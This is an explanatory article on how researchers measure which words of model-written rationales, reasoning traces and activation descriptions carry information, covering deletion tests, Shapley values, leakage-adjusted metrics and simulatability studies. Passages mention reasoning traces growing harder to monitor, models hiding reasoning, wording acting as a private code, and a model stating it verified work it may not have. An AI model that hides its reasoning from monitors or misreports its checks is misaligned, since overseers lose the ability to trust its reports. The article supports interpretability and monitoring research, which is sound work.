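# Which words of a model-written explanation carry information

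## Background: how to tell whether a passage carries information

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Some of this text explains something else that they have written or computed. A rationale is a short justification given with an answer. For example, a model asked whether a litre of water or a litre of oil weighs more may answer "water" and add "because oil floats on water". A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, comes before the answer, as in "The train leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes, so it arrives at 11:05." An activation description is text that one model writes about the numbers inside another. The LessWrong post *some observations about nla explanations* includes several for Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, one of which begins "Structured list format with bullet points establishes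 a game/narrative summary".

A model-written explanation can read well but be wrong, or be correct but useless. To find out which parts matter, experimenters delete a sentence, reword it, have the model regenerate it, or replace it with a false one, then check whether anything that depends on the text changes.

This question matters in practice because people who check AI systems for bad behaviour rely heavily on reading what the systems write. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic described a growing worry that this will work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra are harder to monitor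 than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team therefore puts more emphasis on tools that inspect a model's internal numbers directly. Some of those tools also produce prose, so their users have to decide how much of it to believe.

### Activations and the round trip through text

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers for that token, usually thousands, which the next layer uses as input. This list is the model's activation at that token and layer. It encodes what the model has computed about the text so far, in a form people cannot read.

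Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turn such lists into prose with a pair of language models, together called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The verbalizer receives an activation at a point in its prompt where a word would normally stand, and writes a description of at most about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads that description and tries to produce the original list of numbers. The researchers train the two models jointly so that the reconstruction comes close to the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account for general readers, calls the process a round trip from activation to text to activation. It explains that researchers measure how close the reconstruction comes because nobody knows independently what an activation encodes, so they can't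 mark a description right or wrong directly.

The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Write $h$ for an activation, $\hat h$ for the reconstruction that the reconstructor makes from the description, and $\bar h$ for the average activation over a large body of text. Then

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the average squared distance between the reconstruction and the true activation. The denominator is the same quantity for a baseline that ignores the description and always predicts the average activation. If the baseline's error is 0.50 and the reconstructor's is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, the baseline scores 0, and a reconstructor worse than the baseline scores below 0. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached an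 FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

FVE measures how much a description improves reconstruction over the lazy guess, not whether the description is true or even legible, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean the description is 70% right. It is an average over many activations, and a given description may do far better or worse than the figure suggests. It also scores the text as a whole. The reconstructor uses only the description and what it learned in training, so something in the words must account for the improvement, but identifying which words requires editing them.

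### Text, reader, score, edit

Experiments on rationales, reasoning traces and activation descriptions share one design. Researchers divide the text into spans, which may be words, claims, sentences or paragraphs. They choose a reader, which is whatever uses the text (the model that wrote it, another model, a reconstructor or a person), and a score for how well the reader does its job. Then they edit one span, have the reader try again, and record how much the score changes. That change is the span's importance. For example, if a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly with full rationales and 70 when every rationale lacks its last sentence, the last sentences have an importance of 20 points for that model on those questions.

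Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, worked out the logic of such tests for the related problem of finding which parts of an input (words, pixels, a patient's age) drive a model's prediction. They showed that 26 existing methods differ in only three choices: how they remove a part, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise the results. They trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in everything except one circumstance. Since an explanation is an input to its reader, the same scheme applies almost unchanged. In their notation, $D$ is the set of all spans in the text and $u(S)$ is the reader's score when only the spans in $S$ are left, so $u(D)$ is the score with the whole text and $u(\emptyset)$ the score with none of it.

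How much a span matters depends on the reader. A rationale that restates the question is useless to a reader who has the question but valuable to one who doesn't. The Gemma descriptions are a real example. Nearly all of them have three parts: one on the kind of document, one that quotes and explains the surrounding text, and one on the current token. *some observations about nla explanations* reports that removing the last part before giving the description to the reconstructor raised the error far more than removing the other two together. A person who wanted to know what sort of document the model had been reading would rank the parts the other way round.

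Importance also depends on what the reader is supposed to predict. Two papers from June 2026 measure, in different ways, how important each step in a reasoning trace is for the model that wrote it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts the trace off after each sentence, makes the model answer immediately, and compares that answer with the one it gives after the full trace. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how the probability of each later step depends on each earlier one. The two methods can give different results for the same sentence without either being wrong. Suppose the model has already settled on its answer and then writes a sentence that starts a double-check. The sentence has no importance by the first measure because the answer doesn't change, but it may be quite important by the second because the next few lines would probably not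 have appeared without it.

A passage in an activation description can carry information about at least two things. One is the activation itself, which the FVE scores, and the other is the model's later behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6 partway through a rhyming couplet, replaced its references to a rabbit with references to a mouse, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the running model. The rhyme changed to match in roughly half the attempts.

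### What each edit does to a text

Deleting a span is the simplest edit and the crudest. It removes the span's content along with some length, some formatting and perhaps the noun that a later "it" refers to. The remaining text is unlike those the reader was built to read, so part of any drop in score may come from that difference rather than from the lost content.

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of how deleting words can distort a measure of their importance. A rule-based program rates the smell of a beer from a review by attaching each word of praise or blame to the nearest aspect of the beer. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it correctly returns −0.3, the mild rating that goes with "peculiar". If "Tastes" is blanked out, the program attaches "horrible" to "smell", a link absent from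 the intact sentence, and the rating drops. When Camburu and colleagues average over all possible deletions, "Tastes" comes out twice as important as "peculiar", although the program never uses the verdict on taste to rate the smell.

Rewording a passage is meant to change its words but keep its meaning. If the score stays about the same afterward, the reader was relying on the meaning. If the score falls sharply, either the rewording lost some content or the reader was relying on features of the wording that a person would not notice. In the extreme case, those features amount to a private code.

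Resampling applies to text that a model writes in sequence. The model rewrites the span and continues from there. This compares the original sentence with others that the model could plausibly have written at that point, whereas deletion compares it with a gap. Some theory supports this approach. Covert and colleagues prove that, for any given distribution of data, only one way of removing a feature is consistent with the laws of probability: averaging the model's output over the values that the missing feature could have taken, given the features that remain. Resampling only loosely resembles that average, because it conditions only on the text before the span and also changes everything after it. The result therefore includes the sentence's effect on what the model writes next.

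Falsification replaces a true claim with a false one of the same form. It can distinguish cases that deletion cannot. Suppose deleting a number from an explanation doesn't hurt a reader's performance. The reader may ignore the number, or it may be able to infer it from the surrounding sentences. Replacing the number with a wrong one would not affect a reader that ignores it, but could mislead a reader that can infer it, because the wrong number conflicts with the surrounding sentences.

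### Four ways to sum up the damage

Once the edits are done, the scores still have to become a statement about each span. The most common choice is leave-one-out, which deletes one span and keeps everything else:

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D\setminus\{i\})$$

Keep-only does the reverse. It starts from an empty text and adds the one span:

$$a_i = u(\{i\}) - u(\emptyset)$$

Suppose an explanation has three sentences, A, B and C, and a reader must answer a question with two possible answers. A and B both state the answer in different words, and C is padding. The reader is right 90% of the time with A, B or both, and 50% of the time, which is chance, with neither.

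Leave-one-out gives A a score of 90 − 90 = 0 because B is still there, and B a score of 0 because A is still there. C also scores 0. Deleting the whole explanation lowers the result by 40 points, but these scores alone would make it look empty. Keep-only gives A and B 90 − 50 = 40 points each. This identifies the right sentences, but their scores add up to 80 points when the whole explanation adds only 40.

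The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among partners, deals with the sharing. Start with an empty text, put the spans back one at a time in random order, and note how much the score rises when span $i$ arrives. The average of that rise over all possible orders is the span's Shapley value. In symbols, with $d$ spans,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\bigr)$$

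Three sentences can be added in six orders. Adding A raises the score from 50 to 90 in the three orders where it comes before B, and changes nothing in the other three because B has already raised the score. A's average contribution is therefore 3 × 40 / 6 = 20 points. B also gets 20, C gets 0, and the values sum to the 40 points that the whole text adds. Covert and colleagues list this sum among the properties that uniquely define the Shapley value, along with equal values for spans that contribute equally and zero for a span that never contributes.

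A minimal sufficient set is a set of spans that gives the reader the same score as the full text (or nearly the same, in practice), where removing any span lowers the score. It is used for a different question, which is what spans are enough by themselves. In the example, {A} and {B} are each minimal sufficient sets.

The Shapley value does not make the other measures unnecessary, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose A and B each give half of a clue, so that the reader reaches 90% with both but stays at 50% with only one or neither.

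| Measure | A or B is enough | A and B are both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 points each | 40 points each |
| Keep-only | 40 points each | 0 points each |
| Shapley value | 20 points each | 20 points each |
| Minimal sufficient sets | {A} and {B} | {A, B} |

The Shapley values are identical in the two columns, though the explanations work in opposite ways. Camburu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that gives a film review 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". A person who saw only those values could not tell whether the program needs both words. From the minimal sufficient set, {"nice"}, they could tell that "nice" is enough, but not that the program would use "good" if "nice" were missing. Camburu and colleagues recommend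 using Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets together.

A passage may have several minimal sufficient sets, but many methods return only one. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for a collection of them. Their procedure masks the least important features step by step until it is left with a small set that still supports the decision. It then hides that set and searches again, stopping when what remains no longer supports the decision. On the three sentences above, it would find {A}, then {B}, and then stop, since C leaves the reader at chance. The sets it finds never overlap, so it can miss some. If a review reads "Tastes good, refreshing" and "Tastes" with either adjective is enough for the rating, the first set uses up "Tastes" and the procedure misses the second.

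Researchers' choice of method depends largely on how much computation it needs. Leave-one-out needs one edited text per span. An exact Shapley value needs a version of the text for every subset of spans, which is 8 versions for three sentences and more than a billion for thirty. Each version may need several runs if the reader's answers vary. *SalaMAnder* (2025), which computes Shapley values for parts of a chain of thought, reduces the computation by treating each mathematical expression as a single unit and by sampling subsets. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses leave-one-out by default and lists the simplicity of leave-one-out among its method's limitations.

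Covert and colleagues warn that removing parts one at a time can give near-zero scores to parts that matter a great deal as a group, which is the failure in the left-hand column. A large leave-one-out score is therefore much easier to interpret than a small one. If the edit itself did no damage, a large score shows that this reader could not recover the lost content from the rest of the text. A score near zero may mean that the span carries no information, or that its content appears twice. The simplest way to tell is to delete the suspected duplicates together. In the example, deleting A and B together produces the full 40-point drop.

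### Plausible, faithful, informative

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince a human reader, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. People easily confuse the two, and Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that played no part in the prediction. They think this may be the worst combination.

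Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot measure faithfulness by rating explanations, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in its input to explain its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, so they make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the system decided.

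A deletion test with users as the readers would show that the highlights in that story carry information, because users would make worse decisions without them. That information is about whether the output is correct, so the highlights can get a high importance score and still be completely unfaithful. The same can happen with a rationale that simply gives the answer away, which is one reason some researchers use scores from information theory to measure what a rationale adds beyond the answer.

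Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation is shorter and simpler than the process it describes and must leave something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the two differ. They prefer to ask how faithful a kind of explanation is, for which models, tasks and inputs. The measurement problem was still open six years later. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and so rely on proxy tests. These tests are based on different assumptions and can give different results on different tasks and models.

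Informative text can be false. A clock that runs exactly ten minutes fast is always wrong, but anyone who knows the offset can tell the time by it. A statement is informative to a reader if it varies with the thing in question in a way the reader has learned to use. The reconstructor in an NLA is trained on a very large number of pairs of descriptions and activations, so it is well placed to learn consistent patterns in the verbalizer's mistakes.

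Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a case in which their NLA read activations from a passage about Korean historical records and produced the false claim that the passage mentions the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The claim is a confabulation, a fluent but false statement in an explanation, but it points to the right country and the right kind of document. When they deleted single claims from descriptions of many passages, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction most, deleting false claims related to the passage hurt it less, and deleting unrelated false claims hurt it least. This pattern holds on average but is noisy in single cases, so the effect of deleting one claim is weak evidence about whether that claim is true.

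A true sentence can also carry no information. If every text in the collection is in English, "This text is in English" is true of each one, but a reader loses no information if the sentence is deleted.

Importance comes closest to faithfulness when the reader is the model itself and importance is measured by the effect on the model's own answer. If removing a sentence from a model's reasoning trace changes its answer, and the change isn't just noise or a side effect of cutting the text, the sentence helped lead to the answer. But this doesn't show whether the sentence is accurate. A model may write "I checked this by substituting it back into the equation" and commit to its answer because of those words, whether or not it checked anything.

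## What a rationale adds for an outside reader

Many models give an answer first and justify it afterwards. Editing such a rationale can't change the answer, so experimenters test its effect on a different reader. They ask a second model, or a person, to predict the answer with and without the rationale, and credit the rationale with the improvement. But a reader can also improve by finding the answer in the rationale, and researchers have put a lot of work into separating this effect from the benefit of the explanation.

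### Extracts from the input

The idea has a simpler ancestor, in which a rationale is a passage highlighted in the input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer, such as the phrases that make a film review favourable. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted answer $j$ after reading the input $x$, and let $r$ be the extract that is supposed to explain the prediction. They score the extract in two ways:

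$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x\setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is how much confidence the model loses when the extract is removed from the input, which is the same as leave-one-out with the whole extract as one span. Sufficiency is how much confidence it loses when only the extract remains, so a lower score is better. If a model assigns a 95% probability to a review being favourable, 40% without the extract and 90% with the extract alone, the extract has a comprehensiveness of 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.05.

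DeYoung and colleagues used these scores to compare ways of picking out important words. One way uses attention weights, which control how strongly a model draws on each word. Another is LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of many small deletions. On film reviews, the words picked by attention weights matched the human marks better than LIME's did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is a perfect match), but removing them lowered the model's confidence less than removing LIME's words did (0.129 against 0.187).

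Both formulas require $r$ to be part of $x$, so they can't score free-text explanations, whose sentences aren't in the input. One of the seven datasets, CoS-E, also has explanations that people wrote in their own words, but DeYoung and colleagues left those out. To score them, an experimenter needs a reader that takes both the question and the rationale as input.

### Bits gained

Accuracy is a coarse score for such a reader. A reader that raises its probability for the right answer from 55% to 95% was right both times, so its accuracy doesn't change. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses probabilities instead, based on a theory of usable information.

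Ordinary information theory measures what an ideal reader with unlimited computing power could learn from a text. By that standard an encrypted answer is as informative as a plain one. Usable information is what readers of a chosen kind can actually extract. In practice, researchers pick a type of language model, train one copy to answer with the rationale and another to answer without it, and compare the probabilities that the two copies give to the answer:

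$$\text{bits gained} = \log_2 p(\text{answer}\mid \text{question, rationale}) - \log_2 p(\text{answer}\mid \text{question})$$

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.5 without the rationale and 0.9 with it. The gain is $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = \log_2 1.8$, or about 0.85 bits. The largest possible gain from 0.5 is 1 bit, which would require raising the probability to 1. If the rationale had lowered the probability to 0.25, the gain would have been −1 bit. Averaging the gain over a dataset gives the usable information in that kind of rationale for that kind of reader. Chen and colleagues found that changing the type of model could change their scores.

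### When the rationale gives the answer away

One question in StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require some background knowledge, is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A useful rationale might be that Norris is a person and people can ride horses. The useless rationale "The answer is True" scores nearly the full bit, and probably more than the useful one, because the reader doesn't have to draw any conclusion. Researchers call this label leakage, where the "label" is the answer.

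Discarding every rationale that leaks, or gives away the answer, would leave very few. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that about 85% of the human-written explanations for CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, leak the answer. The figure was about 97% for e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A good argument usually makes its conclusion easy to guess, so Hase and colleagues try to measure what the rationale adds when leakage is held constant, rather than treating leakage as a fault.

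Their reader, which they call a simulator, is a small language model (T5-Base) trained to predict another model's answers. For each example it makes three predictions: from the question and the explanation, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. If it gets the answer right from the explanation alone, the example counts as leaking. Within the leaking group and the non-leaking group separately, they work out how much the explanation improves accuracy over the question alone. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) is the plain average of the two results:

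$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1),\qquad \text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\bigl(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\bigr)$$

Here $k_i$ is 1 if example $i$ leaks and 0 if it doesn't, $n_k$ is the size of the group, and each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the simulator predicts the answer $\hat y_i$ from the inputs after the bar (the question $x_i$, with or without the explanation $\hat e_i$). Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy on their examples by 10 points, while the other 10 mislead the simulator and lower accuracy on theirs by 10 points. The average gain over all 100 is 8 points, but the LAS is 0.

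The correction changed the ranking of explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, one model's explanations let the simulator predict its answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 90.1% for human explanations. But the LAS was −1.3 for the model's explanations and 14.7 for the human ones, so the model's apparent advantage came from explanations that gave away the answer. Another model, which drafts an explanation for every option before choosing one, scored 10.3.

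Hase and colleagues also took the simulator's role themselves on 600 examples. Their judgments of which explanations leak agreed fairly well with T5's (a rank correlation of 0.53), but their LAS scores for individual examples agreed only weakly (0.29). They then asked crowdworkers to rate the explanations, and the ratings didn't track LAS. The best predictor of the ratings was whether the simulator could get the answer from the explanation alone, so asking people which rationales they like is a poor way to screen out leakage.

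LAS has a weakness because it gives the leaking and non-leaking groups of explanations equal weight. If 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the other 3%, and if all of them leak, the score can't be computed.

Chen and colleagues avoid the grouping by changing the baseline. Their metric, REV, compares each rationale with a vacuous one that merely turns the question and answer into a statement. For "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One reader sees only this sentence $b$ and another sees it together with the real rationale $r$. The score for an answer $y$ is

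$$\text{REV} = \log p(y\mid r,b)-\log p(y\mid b)$$

A rationale that only restates the answer should score about zero because $b$ already contains the answer. A positive score means that the rationale adds new support for the answer, and a negative score means that it points to a different answer.

Human-written rationales scored only 0.24 on CoS-E, which has known quality problems, and 0.79 on ECQA, a more careful set of explanations for the same kind of multiple-choice question. On CoS-E, rationales from a T5 model given the right answer scored 0.41, higher than the human ones. The e-SNLI rationales scored 0.08 because most of them follow a template such as "A implies B". Chen and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge how much rationales from four sources add on 230 ECQA questions. REV ranked the sources in the same order as the crowdworkers did, while LAS swapped the bottom two.

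REV gives a high score to reasoning that supports the model's answer, even if the answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues used it to score the reasoning that two older models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, wrote before answering everyday questions. Reasoning that led to wrong answers scored almost as high as reasoning that led to right ones. GPT-3 was right 77% of the time and LaMDA 59%, but their average REV scores were 0.92 and 0.99.

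If the first reader can recover $y$ from the baseline $b$ with certainty, no rationale can improve on it. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this happens with yes/no questions, where the wording of the vacuous sentence reveals the answer. The paper also points out that REV's readers never see the question itself, whereas a human judge would. In one of its tests, a rationale that just repeated the question scored very high, at 0.436.

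Their own method, RORA, tries to make the reader blind to leaks. It has three steps:

1. They train a very small model to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and find the words it relies on most across the dataset. A model this simple can't follow an argument, so the words it uses are probably shortcuts such as "True".
2. They mask those words and have a second model fill the gaps once for each possible answer. The Norris rationale now exists in a copy that ends "The answer is True" and a copy that ends "The answer is False", while the correct answer stays the same in both.
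3. They train the final reader on all the copies, with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them.

The penalty comes from a technique called invariant risk minimisation. The reader $\Phi$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi)=\sum_{e}\Bigl(\mathcal{L}^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\bigl\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}\,\mathcal{L}^e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\rVert^2\Bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{L}^e$ is the ordinary prediction error on copy $e$ of the data. The second term is large when scaling the reader's output up or down by a factor $w$ would reduce the error on one copy, a sign that the reader isn't equally suited to all of them. The number $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. The RORA score is then the gain in log probability over a reader that sees only the question.

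Jiang and colleagues tested the methods on StrategyQA with human-written facts and three kinds of deliberately leaky rationale. The uncorrected column is the plain gain in log probability:

| Rationale | Uncorrected | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.121 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Facts, then "The answer is True" | 0.673 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer as a statement | 0.505 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
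| "The answer is True" alone | 0.673 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The size of the uncorrected scores suggests that they use natural logarithms, so the maximum for a question with two equally likely answers is 0.69, rather than 1 as it would be in bits. "The answer is True" scores close to that maximum. Only RORA gives the facts about the same score with and without the leak and scores both well above the two empty rationales. REV did much better on ECQA, where the answers are different for each question, giving the human rationales 0.284 and the empty ones about zero.

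RORA's scores for individual rationales also matched human ratings more closely than REV's did. On StrategyQA rationales from four language models, the correlation was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. A correlation of 0.36 is still modest, and RORA does not measure whether a rationale is true. Its scores also depend on how $\lambda$ is set. When Jiang and colleagues set it above 100, the reader used almost nothing and all the scores fell towards zero.

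RORA defines a leak as whatever a small model can detect. It could therefore miss a subtle restatement of the answer, and it could count a word as a leak because it tends to appear with one answer, even if that word is a legitimate part of many arguments. No method here has a principled way to distinguish stating a conclusion from making it obvious.

### Is the reader informed or just confused?

Jiang and colleagues rewrote the leaky words instead of masking them because masking can leave behind some of the information it is meant to remove. In English, "not" usually follows an auxiliary verb, so a gap between "did" and "go" is probably a missing "not". In pilot experiments, their readers learned to use such clues.

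The more common worry is the opposite, that the gaps themselves may confuse the reader and lower its score. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how unusual edited film-review sentences are for Google's Gemma-2b. They counted a sentence as abnormal if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the originals. For the general-purpose version of Gemma, deleting the supposedly important words made between 20% and 81% of sentences abnormal, depending on the method that chose the words. Replacing them with a mask symbol made at least 93% abnormal. For a version trained specifically on the task, no kind of edit made more than 2.3% abnormal. The objection is therefore much stronger for general-purpose models, which people now use most, than for models trained on the task.

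Researchers have proposed three remedies. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh prefer the one in which another model fills the gaps with fluent text that favours a different answer, which left between 1% and 11% of sentences abnormal for the general-purpose Gemma. They then count how many words must change before the prediction flips. With one of their editing models and the task-trained Gemma, a simple gradient method needed changes to 33.5% of the words on average, compared with 44.6% for random choice. Two popular methods, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP (an approximation of the Shapley value), did about as badly as random choice. A drawback of this remedy is that the new words are evidence for the other answer. A flip shows that the model responds to the new words, which isn't quite the same as having relied on the original ones.

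Another remedy is to retrain the reader on texts with parts missing, so that training and testing use the same kind of text. This takes a lot of computation if every test needs a new model. The third is to mask random words during the original training, which Madsen (2024) recommends in *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*. Madsen found that the faithfulness of explanation methods normally depends on the model and the task, but that the same methods were consistently faithful on models trained this way. These results apply to the specially trained model, though, and are little help in judging explanations of one already in use.

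This problem affects tests that remove a whole rationale less than tests that cut words out of one, because a question without a rationale is still normal text. LAS also hides the question or the explanation at random while training its simulator, and REV and RORA train a separate reader for the case without the rationale.

### Predicting what the model will do next

A cleaner way around leakage is to ask the reader to predict the model's answer to a different question. An explanation of why a model predicted heart disease in one patient can repeat that prediction without stating what the model will predict for the next patient. But if the explanation describes the model's criteria correctly, it should help a reader work that out. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability.

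Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took real records from seven datasets on topics such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and turned them into yes/no questions or choices between two actions. For six of the datasets, they paired each record with another that differs in at most two features. Five other models then predicted the answer to the second question, having seen the first question and its answer, with or without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver, called normalised simulatability gain:

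$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 out of a possible 27.5 points, or an NSG of about 35%. Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. In the Qwen 3 family, where the full reasoning traces were available, the short explanations helped more than the traces, which were over five times as long.

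Part of this gain comes from correcting a bias in the predictors, which expected the model to change its answer far too often when they had no explanation. For example, gpt-oss-20b predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 18% when it had the explanation. Any text that made the first answer look well founded might have reduced this error. Mayne and colleagues tested this by swapping in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. The models' own explanations did better in every family, which is decent evidence that they contain information other models lack. But explanations from models that knew only the question and the answer still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

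Some explanations did much worse than the average. All five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. Across the moral dilemmas, the NSG was only 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the NSG on the dilemmas was −30%, so its explanations made the predictors less accurate.

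The choice of reader matters here too. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 11.9 points but Gemini 3 Flash's by only 4.8, though Gemini was already much more accurate without them. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, suspect that strong readers often ignore explanations and just do the task. They asked language models to predict the outputs of small text classifiers. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a reader that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. But readers that saw only the task description and the names of the possible answers scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding examples and explanations, including written rationales, changed few predictions. The gains were clearest on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance.

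A small gain in such a test is weak evidence that the explanation is empty, because the reader may not have needed it or used it. Hiding the names of the answers forces the reader to look at the explanations, but it brings leakage back. When Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels like "Class_0", the best-scoring explanation only revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon". They recommend that every such comparison include a deliberately leaky explanation, several different readers, and many cases where the model under study is wrong.

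People seem to gain less than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to variations on StrategyQA questions. The volunteers' accuracy was 61.4% without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. In the same study, explanations from three models improved a weaker language model's predictions by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. The language-model judge agreed with the volunteers' yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time, so its gains are a poor guide to how much people gain.

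The volunteers did become more confident, with their average rating rising from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also settled the new question. Others were persuasive but irrelevant. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a plausible detail turning a correct guess into a wrong one.

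## Cutting and corrupting a reasoning trace

A model uses its reasoning trace as input when it answers, so damage to the trace can change the answer. Experiments on traces are simpler than those on rationales because the same model writes the text and uses it.

### Three tests from 2023

Most of these experiments are based on tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The tests used a chat model with 175 billion parameters, which is old now but gives a useful baseline. For each question in eight multiple-choice sets, the model wrote 100 traces, averaging four sentences each, and was then asked for the single most likely answer.

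In the truncation test, Lanham and colleagues cut the trace after each sentence, starting from an empty trace, and asked the model for its answer each time. If the model already gives its final answer after the first of four sentences, the other three didn't change it. The researchers plotted the share of unchanged answers against the fraction of the trace that remained, and used the area above the curve as the score. The score is roughly the share of answers that differ from the final one, averaged over all the cuts, so a score of 0 means that cutting never changes the answer.

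In the inserted-mistake test, another model rewrites one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continues the trace from there. One question says that 30% of a fictional people, the Huhulians, own a television, and that 24% of those own at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%, one of the options. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model computed 6%, which wasn't an option, and picked 4.67%. The score is calculated as before, with the mistake inserted at different points in the trace.

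| Questions | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic, from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
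| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

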